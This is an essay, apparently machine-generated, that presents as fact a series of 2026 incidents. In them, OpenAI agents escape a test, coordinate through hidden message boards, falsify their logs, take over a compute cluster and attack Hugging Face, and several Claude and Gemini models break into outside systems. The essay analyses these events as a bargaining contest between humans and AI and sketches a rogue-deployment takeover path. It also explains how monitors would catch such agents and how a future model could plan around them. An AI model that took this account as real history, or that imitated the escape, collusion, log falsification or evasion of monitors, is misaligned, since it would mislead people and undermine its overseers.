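Anthropic took longer, and did not find the January incident involving Claude Opus 4.6 until August. Of the three organisations in its July account, the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Hugging Face and PyPI did better, since both acted without help from the company whose model was attacking them.

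In the bargaining model, humans should conclude from this that their chance of winning a small contest was lower than they had thought, but only while the same weaknesses remain. Companies began to fix them soon afterwards. The delays also meant that for days or months only the AI side had any record of a clash. Gibilisco and colleagues found that private learning can raise the risk of war in this situation.

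### How reliable the evidence is

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, so there was no equivalent of Anthropic's replays.

The researchers also had too much to read, since each of the 1,300 transcripts could run to millions of words or word fragments. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The researchers found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Even simple facts took time to establish. Until the third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the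 agents' projects, when it was the name of a leading agent.

The records were partly unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, and most lacked some of the agent's activity. The falsified entries the researchers found were all small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice.

Gaps in the records matter most for conclusions about intention. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the research model wanted lasting power and not just a score. Suppose also that a search of good records would find no sign of a plan for power 90% of the time if the model only wanted a score, and 30% of the time if it wanted power. Finding no sign would then lower the estimate from 20% to about 8%. If gaps in the records raised the 30% to 70%, the estimate would fall only to about 16%.

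The investigation also did not cover the agents' training, what happened after 13 July, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the researchers said that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. METR acknowledged that it knew while drafting the report that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its findings.

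Anthropic's account has a different weakness, since the company was investigating its own models. Its first search missed one incident. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but it relied on Claude to review the suspicious transcripts. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

### Warning shot or security lapse

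After the investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack came out, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and tried to steal answers. Six months earlier, the typical published case of AI cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. She judged that the attack was more than halfway from such cases to a full AI takeover by way of the AI company.

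She reasons that another equally large jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a rogue deployment, copies that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She expected the most advanced agents to be able to do this within six months. The hidden agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect rogue deployments. As the company handed more work to AI, the hidden agents might gain control of the company while governments and armies also depended on its systems.

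Cotra doubts that another warning will be as clear, because the July agents were careless about humans. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and she thinks they could easily have concentrated on human investigators instead. Companies might also play down later incidents. The last part of her interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get".

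Her "halfway" figure is an impression, not a measurement. Her argument about capability has some support, since agents did take over an OpenAI cluster on 19 July. Her argument about motives has less, because wanting to pass a test is very different from wanting to stay hidden for months, and the records don't show how quickly one could turn into the other.

Others see the incidents mainly as security lapses by companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stressed that no Claude model had decided to break out. OpenAI called its own case an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argued that little about the Hugging Face attack was new.

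This view explains how the Claude models got onto the internet. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta's case also began with a configuration error. The view explains the OpenAI case less well, because those agents had to exploit an unknown flaw to get out. It does not explain an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

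A security lapse doesn't explain why the systems carried on once they were out, either. OpenAI described the attack as an outlier, but its findings weaken that description. In one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common as training went on, and in some cases training had rewarded them. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a test, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the remaining tendency would matter again whenever another company made a mistake in isolating its systems.

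The disagreement affects how much humans can expect to learn from later clashes. If the incidents were mostly lapses, companies can correct them and keep learning from small failures. If Cotra is right, visible failures will become rarer as the systems become more dangerous. Her forecast will be hard to check, because a rogue deployment that stayed hidden would look the same as no rogue deployment.

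## What companies, governments and AI systems learned from the incidents

A limited clash brings a settlement closer only if both sides see the outcome and then change their demands. Between July and December 2026, AI companies learned enough to tighten their controls, and the US government's main response was voluntary commitments from those companies. It is less clear who on the AI side could have learned anything, because the agents' runs had ended and OpenAI had locked away the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

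### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's changes are the easiest to trace to the attack. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. On 26 August, OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, was still on hold.

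OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running on the test the agents escaped from. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It also expects staff to pause any activity that sets off one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, after an alert, staff had seen no need to stop the test that the agents escaped from.

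Most of these steps make it harder for an AI system to win a clash, but one is more like offering it better terms. OpenAI is giving models more reward in training for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The agents in July had no reason to expect credit for reporting an impossible task, so a later agent in the same position may have more to gain by stopping. If this works, the result will look much like a settlement, although OpenAI set the terms without negotiating with the agents.

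*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes more findings from September. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The next day, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September, it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour. By November, a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was ready for outside testing.

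Cotra, one of the outside investigators, told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She expects agents to be much more capable in six months and to look for new holes if their motives haven't changed. She wants common rules for every company. If she is right, OpenAI's work on its models' motives will matter longer than its work on isolating them.

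### Who saw the evidence first

In 2026, companies often learned of an incident long before anyone else and largely decided when others heard about it. Bargaining models usually leave out this delay because they treat humans as a single party that learns from a clash all at once.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face had noticed the intruder |
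| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister announced it after a call with Altman |
| Break-ins by Google's Gemini | May | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal had asked Google about them |
| Break-ins by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | By September | Anthropic found them in its own records |

The public learned soonest about the attack that its victim had noticed. The Australian case took 14 weeks to become public. The portal held only aggregate data on health spending, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Even so, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the breach.

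Other AI companies also lacked information. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described industry pressure for a fuller account. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it about a month later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that the company had still not disclosed some matters.

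OpenAI also influenced what the outside investigators looked at by defining the incident as the events of 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on that period, which leaves out the first signs of trouble in May and the agents' takeover of an OpenAI computing cluster on 19 July.

Silence from a company is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company's models are prone to break-ins. Such models have an 80% chance of causing at least one break-in over six months, and safer models have a 20% chance. If the company always disclosed break-ins, six quiet months would lower the outsiders' estimate to 20%. If it disclosed them only half the time, the estimate would fall only to 40%.

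Unequal information could also divide humans over what to offer an AI side. In the worked example, humans made the generous offer once they put the probability that the AI side was strong above 2/3. A company that had seen the AI side win a clash would put this probability at 0.7 and make the generous offer. A government that had not heard about the clash would still put it at 0.5 and insist on the low offer. If the government had the final say, the clash would have made no difference to the terms.

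The gap seems to have persisted into the autumn. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

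These fears are about unreleased models, so they are weak evidence of what people learned from the summer's incidents. They suggest that the people best placed to judge the strength of AI systems had become more worried, but outsiders cannot check whether that worry is justified.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions. The most serious cases would be investigated in more depth, including the agents' motives. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

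### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

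The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of them did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The timing suggests a link to the Hugging Face attack, and a few signatories made the link themselves. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the attack a clear warning sign that people were not ready to handle such systems. An OpenAI employee who signed wrote that recent events had shown the need for more alignment work.

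Most of the evidence, however, points to wider causes. The letter discussed automated research and competition between companies and countries, and did not mention the attack. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the public list from the first day, contains 1,134 signatories and 70 comments, the great majority of them about the speed of progress, competition or the need for international cooperation. Anthropic had called for a global pause mechanism on 4 June, before the attack, and cited its own research on AI systems improving themselves when it endorsed the letter.

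The signatures also don't look much like a reaction to one company's accident. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count from the first evening, when about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. If the attack had been the main reason to sign, we might expect OpenAI's staff to have signed at the highest rate. This is weak evidence, because the companies differ in many other ways, including how many of their staff were already worried about AI. The attack probably drew signatures and attention to a proposal that had other origins.

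Mowshowitz changed his mind more clearly. Before the attack, he would have opposed forcing AI companies in general to slow down. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI might need to stop and fix severe problems with its models' behaviour, and that other companies should check whether they needed to do the same.

Learning from these incidents may not be enough to change what companies do. The letter's signatories argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by not cooperating, even though both would do better if they cooperated. A company might conclude from a clash that its models were dangerous and still carry on because its rivals would. But OpenAI's two pauses show that a company can stop temporarily on its own, at least when its own models caused the trouble.

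### What governments did

The US government was already reviewing advanced models before the attack. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, and the administration kept the supporting voluntary review framework confidential. Officials met the leading AI companies on 4 August to try to clear up confusion about these rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. On 9 September, advocates of AI regulation asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). These events had more to do with the existing review process than with the attack.

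In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the models' behaviour a warning shot. They asked the leading AI companies to agree at once on a common framework for pacing development. The sponsors thought such coordination was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by the rush to build more capable systems.

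On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and company board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the commitments include protections against unintended access to systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

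The commitment on unintended access closely matches what went wrong in the summer, so the incidents probably influenced the accord. But Trump also used the occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord lets the companies set the pace of development, although their employees had asked for a way to control it.

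In December, Reuters reported the accord's first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Nobody can yet judge whether the audits will reveal incidents that companies would otherwise have kept private.

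In September, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The summer's break-ins may have made the channel seem more useful, but the two governments also had their rivalry over AI to discuss. The channel could help them share evidence after a clash and avoid blaming each other for an attack that neither ordered, but it does not give either government a way to bargain with an AI side.

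### The case against new rules

On 25 July, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of its agents' attack on his company so that others could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. By 17 September he was arguing that existing cyber laws were probably enough to govern AI, according to Bolt's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026).

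These positions are consistent if the attack was mainly a cybersecurity problem. A company harmed by a break-in wants to know how it happened and to improve its defenses, whoever the intruder was. Some security specialists also thought that talk of rogue AI distracted from human responsibility. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, responding to OpenAI's account, pointed out that humans had designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and kept it running after warning signs appeared.

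Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, though, that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. If he is right, existing law could let a company escape criminal liability when its agents act without its knowledge, which is when outsiders most need to know what happened. He also thought OpenAI had treated its disclosure more as publicity than as an admission of fault.

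Others thought people were not taking the attack seriously enough. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. Both sides had much the same public facts but disagreed about what the attack meant, so more evidence of the same kind might not settle the disagreement.

### When a warning shot changes policy

The 2026 forum post that compared the Colonial Pipeline attack with the attacks on Ukraine's power grid gives a fuller account of when such events lead to action. It lists eight conditions and applies most of them to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure. It does not assess the Hugging Face attack, so the judgments in the last column of this table are inferences.

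| Condition | What it requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible enough to happen | Met |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent a catastrophe | Probably met |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Met inside AI companies, but hardly outside them |
| Sudden | Its effects come within a short period | Met in July, but less so as later disclosures spread over months |
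| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose views would have to change | Partly met |
| Attributed to AI | People see AI progress as a cause | Mostly met |
| Causes backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Weakly met |
| Response ready | A suitable policy exists, with advocates | Met for audits, but not for a coordinated slowdown |

The attack did not disrupt daily life. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customers' data, and there was nothing like the fuel queues that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack. In this respect it was closer to the attacks on Ukraine's grid.

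The attack is more clearly attributable to AI than the arguments over blame suggest. The post's criterion is only that people see AI progress as a cause, and OpenAI said publicly that its models had carried out the attack. Critics who blamed the company for carelessness were still blaming an AI developer. The post raised the concern that blame for armed robots would fall on police departments and manufacturers, but here the developer and the operator were the same company.

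The attack falls shortest in provoking backlash. The post predicts that anger over a cyberattack will tend to turn into support for using AI in defence. Delangue's request for computing resources and an accord signed alongside promises of more data centres both fit this pattern. It is harder to judge how surprising the attack was. OpenAI called it unprecedented, but people who had followed earlier cases of models cheating on tests had less reason to change their views.

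The last condition may explain the form of the government's response. According to the post, a crisis often opens the way for policies that are already available and seem easy. Companies could promise audits within weeks, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" had argued that the tools for a deliberate slowdown did not exist.

The framework is demanding if an event must meet all eight conditions. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met, an event would meet all eight only about 17% of the time. But the conditions are probably related, since a frightening event is also more likely to cause backlash. Some responses also do not need every condition. OpenAI, for example, changed its monitoring without any public backlash against AI. According to the post, effective governance might also come through many smaller steps.

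### Who learns on the AI side

A state's government usually survives a lost battle and can learn from it, but each agent in the Hugging Face attack existed only for the length of its run. Its discoveries were then lost unless it had left a record that another agent could find.

For a while, the agents' message board served as that record. The first known note dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked others for a missing file. OpenAI found that such exchanges often began when an agent left notes for itself and other agents came across them. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service that held the board and erased the messages without realising what they were. Within days, agents had started a new board by writing messages in directory names.

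Humans had therefore wiped out the AI side's shared memory, with little effect. The later agents probably did not know that a board had existed, so they could not have learned caution from losing it. Their shared tendency to look for such channels was in the model's weights, not in its notes.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency like this without leaving any memory of particular events. In one of the training runs behind the research model, severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. OpenAI believes the habit of communicating grew out of its efforts to train agents to work in teams. This kind of learning differs from that in models of war, where a state revises its estimate of its chances. The agents became more inclined to evade limits, whether or not they had a better idea of how strong humans were.

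The attack took place during an evaluation, which does not normally change a model's weights, so the research model probably gained no lasting knowledge of Hugging Face's defences. Nolan quotes OpenAI as saying that it later deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it. The weights still exist, so the model could in principle run again, but OpenAI would decide whether to give it any information about the July attack.

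GPT-5.6 Sol remained in use, and the copies that helped Wijk and colleagues with their investigation had detailed evidence of what other copies had done in the attack and how humans had responded. But each of those copies also worked within a single run, and there is no evidence that later copies remember what they read.

If the next AI system does not learn what a clash revealed, a settlement may become impossible. In the earlier example of a narrowly failed escape, both sides would accept any share for the AI side between 0.55 and 0.7 after the clash. If a successor that doesn't know about the clash again puts its chances at 0.8, it will accept nothing below 0.7, leaving 0.7 as the only share both sides would accept. Any remaining disagreement about costs could then prevent a deal.

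### What later models might know

Later AI systems could learn about the incidents from public text. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have published long accounts, and journalists and bloggers have written many more. Developers may include these in training data, and agents with web search can already read them. The agents in July had read the paper describing their test and acted on what they found there.

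An AI system could use such accounts to judge its chances of success. From OpenAI's, it would learn that the check the agents feared did not exist, that the company's current monitors would have caught them, and how quickly staff now have to respond to alerts. This might persuade the system that a similar attempt would fail, but it might equally help it plan around the monitors. Publication gives both sides the same evidence, as the learning models require, but it also reveals human defences to a future opponent.

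There seems to be no public evidence that a later model has behaved differently because it knew about these events. In its August account, OpenAI described what it was teaching its models but not whether they would know why. Its new training environments are meant to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks, and a model could learn both without knowing about the Hugging Face incident.

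The best evidence of changed behaviour is that newer Claude models did much better in Anthropic's rebuilt version of the Mythos 5 incident. But they differ from Mythos 5 in other ways, so the improvement may have little to do with the incident. OpenAI's concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra in September suggest that a company can study an incident closely and still find unauthorised behaviour in its next model.

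Anthropic's replay method could test more directly how knowledge of the July attack affects a model. Researchers could replay the same run with and without an account of the attack and its consequences, and see whether the account made the model more likely to stop. They could also vary what the account said about human defences. If the model became more cautious only when it read that monitoring was strong, that would suggest it was weighing its chances. If it became equally cautious whatever the account said, it might have recognised the kind of behaviour its developers wanted to prevent.
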